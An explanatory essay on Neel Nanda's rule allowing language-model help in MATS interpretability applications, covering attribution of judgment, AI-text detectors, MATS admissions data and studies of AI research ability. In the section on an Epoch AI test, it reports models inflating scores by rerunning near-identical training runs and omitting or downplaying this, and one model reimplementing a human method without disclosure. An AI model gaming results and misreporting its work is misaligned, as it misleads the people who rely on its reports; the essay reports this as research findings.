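# Neel Nanda's rule on using language models in MATS applications

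## The application task and what the rule says

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and trains newcomers to the field through MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research. He has worked with about 60 scholars, according to his MATS page, *Neel Nanda*. He chooses scholars by setting applicants a research project of about 12 hours and reading their write-ups. Applicants may use language models such as Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT for any part of the work, and Nanda encourages them to, but he warns that he will reject write-ups that read like careless machine text.

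The MATS fellowship pays for twelve weeks of research under an established mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, but as recently as November 2025 it stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. MATS says the fellowship had 631 alumni by August 2026. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda, and Nanda runs one. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, MATS's study of its own admissions, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of about 120.

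Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain what it does. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in September 2025, described it as looking at the numbers inside a model instead of at its output. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post written with Nanda and six colleagues, described how the Google DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work aimed directly at making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic toward present-day safety work. These shifts matter to applicants because Nanda judges them partly on whether they have picked a problem worth solving.

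### The task and the phases after it

Applicants choose their own problem in mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda provides a long list of suggestions. He will consider any project that shows strong research skill, though he is more excited by projects close to his own interests. In August 2025 those interests were "model biology", the study of a model's high-level traits, and applied interpretability, where the methods have to do something useful. He held basic science projects to a higher standard. He also advised people to try the obvious thing first, and gave the example of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. They are useful, he wrote, but people easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do.

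The applicant then spends about 12 hours on the problem, and at most 20. General study beforehand does not count toward the limit, so newcomers can take as long as they need to learn the basics. The applicant sends Nanda a write-up and an executive summary, for which he allows up to two more hours. He tells people not to rush the writing. Someone who has already done interpretability research can submit that instead, but he holds it to a higher standard. MATS also wanted a pre-application from everyone that season, according to its *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*.

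Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and presents the evidence and analysis clearly. Suppose an applicant suspects that a model's written reasoning on arithmetic problems plays no part in its answers. The applicant could alter one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. But the model might also have corrected the altered step, so a careful applicant would design a second test to distinguish between the two explanations. Much of what Nanda can learn from such a project comes from choices like these.

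About 32 applicants advance to what Nanda calls the exploration phase, which is five paid weeks online. For the first three weeks, they work part time, studying, reading papers and trying research projects that last a few days. They spend the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. The sprint largely decides which eight or so continue to the research phase, twelve paid weeks in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. An earlier version dates back at least to the winter of 2023–24, for which MATS announced that his scholars would spend two weeks learning remotely and two more on a sprint in pairs.

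The write-up decides only the first round of selection. If it makes someone look better than they are, with or without a language model's help, that person gets five weeks online and then has to produce a sprint project. About three in four participants go no further with Nanda, though some find another mentor, as five did in the eighth MATS cohort. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works for Nanda, offers to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda does not take. But a good researcher who sends a poor write-up never reaches the sprint and can only apply again.

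### Why he sets a task

Nanda runs his selection in parallel with the rest of MATS, which selects differently. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked for an applicant's background, some short answers and two references. Applicants in empirical research then took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill, and mentors often added their own interviews and tests. In its general advice, MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates have a relevant track record and credible references. In a 2024 comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda described his process as having no interviews and relying heavily on a work task (or work test), a selection exercise that imitates the job.

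Nanda says he aims to find the best applicants, including those who do not look good on paper, and to judge their potential as well as their record. He considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research, especially for people who have never done interpretability work. He also wanted the task to be worthwhile for the people he turns down, and reports that some of them enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research careers.

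Nanda's intake is consistent with that aim. The four cohorts before August 2025 included nine doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning, but also seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Five of the eight scholars in the eighth cohort arrived with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. However, a varied intake does not show that the task predicts research ability better than references and interviews would, and Nanda calls his assessment "super noisy". MATS's stream-by-stream analysis of its admissions data does not settle the question either, because it leaves out his separate process. The task takes applicants at least 12 hours, while the first stage of the general application takes a few.

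### What he grades

Nanda says he values clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism and pragmatism in an application. He explains only taste, which he describes as choosing interesting problems and making good decisions.

In his account of what a research supervisor does, Nanda uses "research taste" for a group of conceptual skills that he distinguishes from day-to-day coding and execution. They include picking a good problem, knowing when to leave a dead end, thinking of other explanations for a result, and recognizing when the evidence is strong enough. He argues that people acquire these skills slowly because research gives poor feedback on them, but that using them takes very little time. He can therefore use his own to help a pair of scholars in a short weekly meeting.

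Skepticism here means looking for ways one's own result could be wrong and testing them, so it overlaps with taste in experiment design. Pragmatism fits Nanda's advice to start with the obvious method. The list does not define either word, so these interpretations rely on his wider advice.

### The rule on language models

The rule is a short answer in the Q&A that Nanda published with his August 2025 call for applications. Applicants may use language models, and he "strongly" recommends that they do, because he considers the models a crucial research tool that is especially useful to people getting into a new field. Applicants have at most 20 hours, so those who work without the models will probably get less done, and Nanda's answer doesn't offer them extra credit.

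Nanda is equally permissive about what applicants can use language models for. He mentions coding, writing and "whatever you want", which, read literally, includes choosing the problem, designing the experiment and interpreting the result. By contrast, MATS's general rule for summer 2026 barred applicants from using a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allowed it.

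Nanda's one stated reason for allowing language models is that he wants to gauge "how well you'll do as a researcher", and he counts the tools a person would really use as part of that. A work test is meant to resemble the job. If researchers use language models every day, a test without them doesn't match the job and may favor people who are good at the parts that software now does. The argument assumes that applicants will use the models in the test as they would in the job, but someone with 12 hours and a place at stake may delegate more than they would over a 12-week project.

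Applicants may use language models, but they are responsible for ensuring that their code and writing are high quality, so they cannot blame the model for a bug or a false statement. In this answer, Nanda does not ask them to disclose what they used or keep a record of it.

Nanda ends the rule by saying that well-written write-ups are welcome and that he will automatically reject documents that "read like LLM slop". LLM stands for large language model, and "slop", which he does not define, commonly means fluent text that is careless or empty. Because he judges how the document reads, an applicant could draft every sentence with a model, edit carefully and pass, while someone who wrote vague, padded prose by hand could fail. The automatic rejection applies only to the document. Poor code presumably counts against an applicant under technical skill, but Nanda does not threaten to reject applications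 for code that looks machine-made.

### The tools he recommended in 2025

Nanda recommended Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, in place of the standard editor VS Code. For work in the browser, he recommended Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He expected that readers might suspect him of promoting his employer's product, and gave his reasons: the model was free, fairly fast and among the best available, and it could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. He thought the top paid models from other companies were also great choices, but they could not take in as much text.

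That capacity mattered because he had compiled a folder of reference material for applicants. It contained documentation and source code for the field's main software libraries, tutorials (some from ARENA, a technical boot camp), key papers and his own blog posts. He told applicants that, by default, they should load a single 600,000-token file of the most important documents into Gemini before asking it anything. Giving a model the right documentation reduces guesswork about how a specialized library works.

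The product names date from August 2025, and newer models have come out since. The practice of giving a model the relevant sources is less dated. The rule itself names no product, so it applies to later models as written.

### Versions of the rule

Nanda revises his application materials between rounds, and in August 2025 he pointed returning applicants to a summary of the changes. He had announced the previous round, with applications due on February 28, 2025, in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*. The round after August's opened in November. Ha (2025) gave its timetable on behalf of MATS in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, with the same two phases and approximate numbers.

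| Stage | Round of August 2025 | Round for summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications due | August 29, 2025 | December 23, 2025 |
| First decisions | September 16 | about January 12, 2026 |
| Exploration phase, online, about 32 people | September 29 to October 31 | February 2 to March 6 |
| Decisions on the research phase | November 6 | mid-March |
| Research phase, in person, about 8 people | January 5 to March 27, 2026 | June 1 to August 21 |

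Ha's notice does not mention language models. The August 2025 text is the latest wording found, and it is unclear whether Nanda changed the rule for the summer 2026 round or afterward.

### What the text leaves to inference

Nanda's August 2025 answer does not state that the reasoning in an application must be the applicant's own, but two things he writes suggest it. First, he makes applicants responsible for the quality of what they submit, and a person can hardly vouch for an analysis they do not understand. Second, he grades taste, truth-seeking and skepticism, and he wants to assess the applicant's potential. If a model picked the problem, chose the experiments and raised the doubts, a high grade on those criteria would mostly reflect the model's abilities, and he could use the model without taking on a trainee.

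The inference is reasonable, but it does not necessarily follow from the wording of the rule. Nanda makes applicants responsible for the quality of their code and writing, but he does not attach a similar responsibility to choosing a hypothesis or deciding to stop. His reason for allowing the tools also counts against the inference, because it implies that researchers who would ask a model for hypotheses in the job may do so in the test. An applicant who took a hypothesis from a model, checked it and then tested it well would not have broken the published rule.

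## What it means for the judgment to be the applicant's own

Requiring the judgment to be the applicant's own could mean that applicants must work unaided, that they must make the decisions themselves, or that they must be able to defend the result. Defending a result means explaining why they ran each experiment, what it showed, and what finding would have changed their mind.

Nanda encourages applicants to use models, so he cannot be demanding unaided work. His text best supports a demand that applicants be able to defend the result, because he holds them responsible for what they submit. This is still a small inference, since a newspaper editor is responsible for articles they could not have reported, and Nanda does not say that he will question applicants about their write-ups. Only the grading criteria support a demand that applicants make the decisions.

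One reason not to read that last demand too strictly is that when Nanda suggests an experiment in a weekly meeting and a scholar runs it, the paper is still the scholar's. An applicant who takes a suggestion from Gemini is in a similar position, except that Nanda is still trying to find out what the applicant can do.

### Which decisions count

Nanda uses "research taste" to cover decisions throughout a project. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, defines it more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises*, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. An applicant who picks a problem from Nanda's list of suggestions has shown little taste by Olah's definition, but can still show it in Nanda's sense, because most of a project's decisions come after choosing the problem.

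Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Someone debugging an experiment knows within minutes or hours whether they have succeeded. Feedback on a write-up or on their understanding of the field's concepts takes days. It takes weeks to learn whether they chose the right next experiment or gave up on a direction at the right time, and months to learn whether a research idea was any good. Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year on their choice of problems. Nanda compares learning taste to training a neural network on very little data.

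This suggests that the choice of problem should count for less in an application than it might seem to. Nanda thinks choosing problems is the slowest skill to learn, so he can hardly expect newcomers to have it. He tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, and his list of problems lets applicants do the same. He still grades the choice, though, and picking well from a list takes some judgment.

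The later decisions fit better into 12 hours. Applicants have to design a test that cleanly separates two hypotheses. They also have to think of other explanations, and Nanda advises spending five minutes listing the ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it. They have to judge when they have enough evidence, and he warns them that being convinced of a result is very different from the result being true. Finally, they have to know when to change course. His rule of thumb is to try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, so a stuck applicant would face that choice at least once during the task.

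Nanda suggests that people get a model's help with these decisions by asking it to attack their argument, and by pretending that a friend wrote the argument so that the model doesn't flatter them. In September 2025 he thought this probably wouldn't work but might help.

### An invented example

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, with a high score counting as "false". An LLM writes all the code. The probe is right on 96% of the test statements, half of which are false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

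Before claiming to have found a falsehood detector, the applicant reads through the data and notices that the false statements tend to be longer. A classifier that uses only length scores 94%. The applicant then builds a test set in which the true and false statements have matching lengths, and the probe's score falls to 61%.

So the probe was mostly detecting length, but the 61% still needs interpreting. With 200 test statements, the standard error for guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so 61% is about three standard errors above chance and probably not luck. With 40 statements, the standard error would be about 8 points, and luck would be a plausible explanation. We also can't conclude that the model does not represent truth. Length nearly determined the labels in the probe's training data, so training favored weights that track length, whatever else the activations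 contain. A new probe trained on length-matched statements might do much better.

The judgment here is the applicant's own, because they thought of the rival explanation, designed the tests and changed the conclusion, even though the LLM wrote all the code.

Now suppose the LLM proposes the check. The applicant shows it the 96% and asks what could be wrong, and it lists ten possible problems, including length. The applicant still asked the question, chose length as the problem worth pursuing and knew how to interpret the 61%. Nanda recommends this way of working. It seems fair to give such an applicant a little less credit for originality and nearly as much for skepticism.

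The case is different if the applicant runs the check because the LLM suggested it, pastes in its interpretation and cannot explain why matching the lengths matters. The write-up could be identical, and if it is correct and reads well, the published rule does not exclude it. But the applicant could not say whether to retrain the probe, or what to do if the score had fallen to 85% instead, so Nanda would be grading the LLM's judgment.

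Or the applicant could do all the research and have the LLM draft only the prose. The rule allows this outright, and Nanda has worked in much the same way. For a post about the research process, he gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 200,000 tokens of his old posts and a long voice memo, and he thanked it as his "co-author". But the LLM's draft could get the emphasis wrong. A draft that leads with the 96% and mentions the 61% near the end would misrepresent a careful experiment.

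### The argument for testing people with their tools

Nanda gives a one-sentence reason for allowing language models. Spelled out, the argument behind it might run as follows:

1. Researchers work with language models.
2. A selection test should resemble the work.
3. When candidates have the same tools, judgment is what separates them.

Conclusion: let candidates use the tools, and grade the result.

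Nanda comes close to stating premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a reconstruction, but without something like it we would have little reason to expect the grades to reflect taste or skepticism.

Premise 1 was safe to assume in 2025 and is safer now. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his scholars had become strikingly better over six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how much this speeds up Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work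 probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

But AISI adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If so, their part of the job has shifted toward the decisions Nanda says he grades, and a test without models looks even less like the job.

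Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Nanda's task resembles research in its tools and open-endedness, but it is much shorter. Some research decisions take weeks to prove right or wrong, and 20 hours is mostly too short to tell. Applicants also don't have a mentor who can catch their mistakes, as scholars do. Finally, Nanda wants to assess potential, and resemblance to the job is only a proxy for that, because two applicants might submit equally good work even though one would learn much faster over the following months.

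Premise 3 has a small problem and a large one. The small problem is that applicants don't have quite equal tools. The free model Nanda recommended in 2025 narrowed the gap between applicants who could pay and those who could not, but agents that run experiments for days can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Applicants also differ in how well they use the same model, though that is arguably a research skill Nanda should want to measure.

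The main problem is that the models may supply good judgment themselves. If an applicant's judgment, of quality *a*, adds to the model's, of quality *m*, then the submission's quality is roughly *a* + *m*, and giving everyone the same tools doesn't change how applicants rank. But if the submission is only as good as the better of the two, everyone whose *a* is below *m* can submit work of quality *m* by deferring to the model, and the test can't tell those applicants apart. Which case is closer to the truth depends largely on how good the models are.

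### How much research judgment current models have

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to Nanda's task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on language models' personas and one on detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was given before. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in credits, plus a separate computing budget, to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if for a top conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

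The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses were sensible, and the human authors recognized their own early ideas in them. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and never found a new one, though it had over 100 hours left.

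AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later objected to. But they mixed the serious flaws in with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. These systems were bad at recognizing which objection mattered and rebuilding the project around it. An applicant who can do both is therefore contributing something, even if an LLM suggested the length check.

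Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Still, they studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test by the research group Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. Models had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing baseline. Their gains were compared with those from a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it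 slowed training, and after adjusting for that the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that they recognized the effect this would have. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tended to drop attractive claims in favor of negative results. The pressure to raise a single score may explain the difference, but two studies are not enough to tell. Either way, an applicant who pasted in such a write-up unchecked would be responsible for it under Nanda's rule.

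Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reimplementing that method without disclosing it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Knowing the method was not enough to match it, which suggests that some of the missing skill lies in persisting with an idea until it works.

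Newer evidence is less favorable to premise 3. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure skill at designing experiments separately from coding. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked on eight machine learning tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the human needs 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

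That is a strong result for one of the decisions Nanda cares about. It does not apply directly to his task, because each of the eight tasks had a score the researcher could use to track their progress, and interpretability projects rarely have one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

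They also found the models worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A researcher with the same habit might report the invented probe's 61% without checking how many statements it was based on.

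TasteVal does not test the choice of problem, but *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The study had six models write over 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with human papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the level at which the papers matched one another. They overlapped with human work much more on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches, though partly because human papers also share problems more often than methods.

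Matching what people went on to do is a doubtful measure of taste, since it penalizes a good idea that nobody else had. The model that matched best, Llama 4 Scout, got the worst ratings from human reviewers, and those ratings are better evidence of taste. Eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They thought the AI proposals were much less likely to succeed than the human papers (an average of 50 out of 100, against 71) but almost as well presented (58 against 63). Most of the models were small or open-weight, however, and the strongest ones of late 2026 might do better.

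There is a little evidence on those. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Most of these comparisons are between models and experts or published research, but many of Nanda's applicants are new to the field. He wrote in September 2025 that models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. So *m* probably already exceeds *a* for most applicants when the task is designing experiments toward a clear goal, and good design in a write-up is weak evidence about the applicant. Applicants can add more when they decide which objection is serious, whether a result is more than noise, and when to abandon an approach. Premise 3 holds better for those decisions, at least for now. But to grade them, Nanda has to work out who made them from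 a finished document, which is the same whether or not the applicant can explain the length check.

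## Why other selection processes restrict AI help

The rest of MATS deals with this problem mostly by not letting applicants write with language models. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* prohibits applicants for the winter 2027 cohort from using them to write "any part of your application" unless a work test or form explicitly permits it. MATS monitors for language model use and may disqualify applicants it catches.

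Nanda's permission fits the exception because his task is a work test and his instructions explicitly allow LLMs. Someone applying to both his stream and others can draft the interpretability write-up with Gemini but must write the rest without AI. According to one applicant, the application process for the autumn 2026 cohort also included a coding test that supplied an AI assistant.

The two rules also cover different kinds of evidence. MATS asked winter 2027 applicants for two answers of about 200 to 600 words each. A reader has to judge answers that short mostly by their prose, which an LLM can produce from a brief prompt. Nanda receives an account of at least 12 hours of experiments, so he can also judge the choices the applicant made in the research.

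### The attribution objection

The main objection to Nanda's rule is that a finished document does not show who did the thinking.

Academic conferences have the same difficulty. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, took a conservative approach to AI writing in its track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track's chairs wrote that AI-generated text is often slick but can stray from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to check it. They also wrote that when the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit. Nanda faces both problems. His threat to reject slop makes applicants responsible for the checking, but it doesn't settle who deserves credit for good text.

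Employers have a similar complaint. Willison (2026) quotes Tom MacWright, who had started receiving job applications clearly cowritten by an LLM. They linked to LLM-generated portfolio sites, which linked to LLM-generated code projects, where even the notes describing each code change were machine-written. MacWright objected that he learned nothing about the applicants except which tools they used. Nanda would find that information useful, but not enough to assess an applicant.

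### How applicants with machine-written text fared at MATS

An analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applications gives some idea of how common LLM writing was. The analysis is dated May 10, 2026, but has no named author, and it is on a separate website that MATS does not appear to link to. It uses anonymized application records and mentor evaluations from several cohorts, so it probably comes from someone with access to MATS's internal data.

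The analyst used scores from Pangram, the AI-text detector that the NeurIPS chairs also used. Pangram scored each answer from 0 (human) to 1 (AI, with high confidence). MATS reports that 772 of the 2,104 applicants with any scored text, or 37%, had at least one answer at 0.9 or above. Pangram flagged about half the answers on technical governance but only 7% and 12% of the two sets of writing samples.

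Applicants whose answers Pangram flagged were less likely to be "ranked", meaning that mentors in at least one stream put them on their list of preferred candidates. Being ranked did not guarantee an offer. On one question that nearly everyone answered, mentors ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants whose answers Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answers it scored as human. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

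However, the detector's score only weakly predicted who got ranked. The analyst calculated an AUC of 0.574, which means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a lower AI score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Among the 765 applicants in empirical research who reached the final stage, the AUC was 0.552.

We can't tell from these numbers whether reviewers penalized text for looking machine-written or for being worse. Applicants who delegated their answers may also have been weaker or less committed to begin with. Some of the reviewers were LLMs, which screened applications in the first stage and scored them against rubrics in the second. Flagged applicants scored slightly lower on those rubrics too.

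It is also unclear whether these applicants were breaking a rule. The page for MATS's summer 2026 program now has the same ban as the winter 2027 FAQ, but the answers around it describe the research tracks of a later round, so the ban may have been added later too. The analyst recommended making the policy on AI use more explicit, which suggests it had not been very clear.

Nanda's selection ran separately, so none of this measures it. The two processes could give very different results for the same people. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort), 14 of Nanda's trainees had failed the central second stage, but 57% of them were still ranked, mostly through his process. Fourteen people are too few to show which process was better.

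### When AI use matched the top scores

The evidence most worrying for Nanda comes from a test of research taste, one of the qualities he grades. In summer 2026, many of the empirical streams had applicants take this structured test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a fictional nanobot scenario. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took it, 24 of whom are labelled "Cheated" for misusing AI tools.

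| Label | People | Mean score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The 24 applicants scored about 14 points above the average of everyone else and about as well as the top tier, so the score alone could not have separated them from the best applicants. Mentors ranked only three of them, about the rate for the bottom tier. The mentors seem to have disregarded the scores once they had evidence of AI misuse.

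We would expect this if a submission is as good as the better of the applicant's judgment and the model's. If MATS had allowed AI on this test, many more people could presumably have scored around 64, and MATS would have learned little about any of them from that score.

The 24 people are limited evidence, partly because MATS does not explain how it identified them. If implausibly good answers drew attention, the group would contain a higher share of high scorers than AI users in general. Anyone who used AI without being caught would count as an honest taker. Some of the 24 might also have scored well without AI. The exercise involved no experiments, and judging a fictional research direction is easier to delegate to a model than carrying out a real one. In Nanda's task, a model could at least run into the later failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their agents.

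### What other selectors are trying to protect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried two policies. Willison (2025) quoted its job application form in early February 2025. Anthropic encouraged employees to use AI at work but asked applicants not to use AI assistants during the application process. It wanted to understand their personal interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system" and to evaluate their communication skills without AI help. The next question on the form asked why they wanted to work there. Fortune (2025) reported that the request covered every job, including account executive and legislative analyst.

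That policy makes most sense for the question about motivation. A researcher can reasonably use an experiment that Claude suggests, but an applicant's stated reason for wanting a job isn't much use to an employer unless it's true.

Anthropic relaxed the policy in July 2025. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants write the first draft of their resume and answers themselves, but may use Claude to refine them and to prepare for interviews. They must do take-home assessments and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. For example, a candidate who led a software migration may ask Claude for ways to quantify its impact, but may not ask Claude to write the answers or invent experience.

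Anthropic now restricts AI help so that applicants describe themselves truthfully and it can see their skills unaided. Its default is nearly the reverse of Nanda's. Anthropic lets applicants polish their prose with Claude but is strict about AI use in take-home work, while Nanda allows any tool in the take-home work and warns that he may reject applications for bad prose. Anthropic can let Claude polish a resume because it will later watch the candidate think in a live interview, but Nanda's first round, as he described it in 2024, has no interview.

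A recruiter's experience suggests that Nanda is right to worry about prose. In a thread started by nielsrolf on the forum LessWrong, the recruiter described letting candidates use LLMs for writing, because a ban would be hard to enforce, and asking them to disclose how. The vast majority used Claude to polish their answers. The recruiter came to think allowing this was a mistake, because the polish diluted people's original thoughts and made each response resemble those of 50 other candidates. Another participant suggested running every application through an LLM to put them all in one preferred style, but the recruiter worried that a second rewrite would remove even more of the signal.

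The recruiter wanted to preserve the differences between candidates. Nanda's applicants choose their own problems and produce their own results, which should keep their write-ups more distinct than 50 answers to the same question. But if many applicants ask a model for a promising interpretability project, it may give them similar suggestions, and Nanda's rule doesn't prevent that.

Caltech tests ownership of the work more directly. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reported that applicants who submit research projects upload them to an AI chatbot, which interviews them about the work on video. Faculty then review the recording. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, said the central question is "Can you claim this research intellectually?" This is close to asking whether applicants can defend the result, the demand that Nanda's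 text best supports. Caltech began using the tool in autumn 2025, and Gecker gives no results from it.

### Are the bans worth their costs?

Bans are hard to enforce, even when people have explicitly agreed to them. ICML, another major machine learning conference, ran two policies for peer reviewers, one allowing LLMs and one forbidding them. According to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers broke LLM rules they had agreed to, and the conference rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. ICML caught these reviewers but had no way to count those it missed. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggested that the difficulty of policing a ban may have been one reason Anthropic changed its policy, though Anthropic itself did not give that reason.

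An unevenly enforced ban rewards people who ignore it and don't get caught. On the taste test, an applicant who followed the rules competed against people who may have gained 14 points by breaking them. Nanda avoids this unfairness by letting applicants use language models.

Detectors also make mistakes, and an applicant who submits several answers is more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers. If the errors are independent, someone who submits three answers has a 1 − 0.99³ chance, or about 3%, of at least one false flag. Among 2,104 applicants who wrote everything themselves, the detector would flag about 60. That is far below 772, so at this error rate most of the flags would reflect real AI use, but 60 is still a lot of people to disqualify by mistake.

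The mistakes may affect some applicants more than others. MATS's analyst warns of false positives among non-native English writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit text they wrote themselves. MATS reports in *Applying to MATS* (2026) that about half of its fellows are international. Many of those fellows presumably learned English as a second language, and a ban on writing help can leave them with awkward sentences that obscure good research. In the same post, MATS acknowledged Claude's help with wording and structure, but it is unclear whether its applicants could accept similar suggestions.

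A more basic problem is that detectors measure who wrote the sentences, while the attribution objection is about who had the ideas. A detector could flag an applicant who did all the thinking and had Claude rewrite the draft, yet pass one who took every idea from Claude and rewrote them in plain English. A ban on AI writing therefore gives Nanda little of what he needs. It makes more sense for Anthropic's original question about motivation, or for a policy job where writing is much of the work.

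Even a test that everyone takes honestly may measure the wrong thing. MATS's analyst found that scores on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test, predicted admission across three cohorts but barely correlated with mentors' later evaluations. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because few people with low scores got in. Still, the finding is a reason to consider, as Nanda does, whether a test resembles the job as well as who did the work.

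### Disclosure, work logs and oral defense

If Nanda continues to allow language models, he could still ask applicants for evidence of their own contribution. The easiest option is disclosure, with applicants listing the decisions that most changed the project and saying where each idea came from. Asking only "Did you use AI?" would be nearly useless, because he encourages everyone to use it. Applicants would have less reason to lie than under a ban, since they would not be admitting to breaking a rule. But they would know that he grades taste, and might expect less credit for an idea they attributed to Gemini. The recruiter who asked for disclosure still regretted allowing LLM writing, because knowing that Claude had polished an answer did not reveal what the candidate originally thought.

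Work logs would be harder to fake. A saved chat history could show whether the applicant or the LLM first suspected that the invented truth probe was detecting length, and what the applicant did with the suggestion. It would come closer than any other evidence to showing who made each decision. But applicants could ask their questions in a separate chat and not submit it, and MacWright's job applicants show that a record of code changes can be generated too. Logs from 12 hours of work would also take a long time to read, and applicants who know someone will read them may stop asking the naive questions that help them learn. Nanda could reduce the reading by requesting logs only from applicants close to the cutoff.

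I think a short oral defense best fits the rule as written, because it tests whether applicants understand the work they are responsible for.

The interviewer could ask what the applicant would have concluded if the probe's score had fallen to 85% instead of 61%, or which result would have made them abandon the project. Someone who pasted in the LLM's interpretation would probably struggle to answer. Interviewing 64 people, two for each place in the exploration phase, for 15 minutes each would take 16 hours. Nanda could split the interviews with former scholars or record them, as Caltech does.

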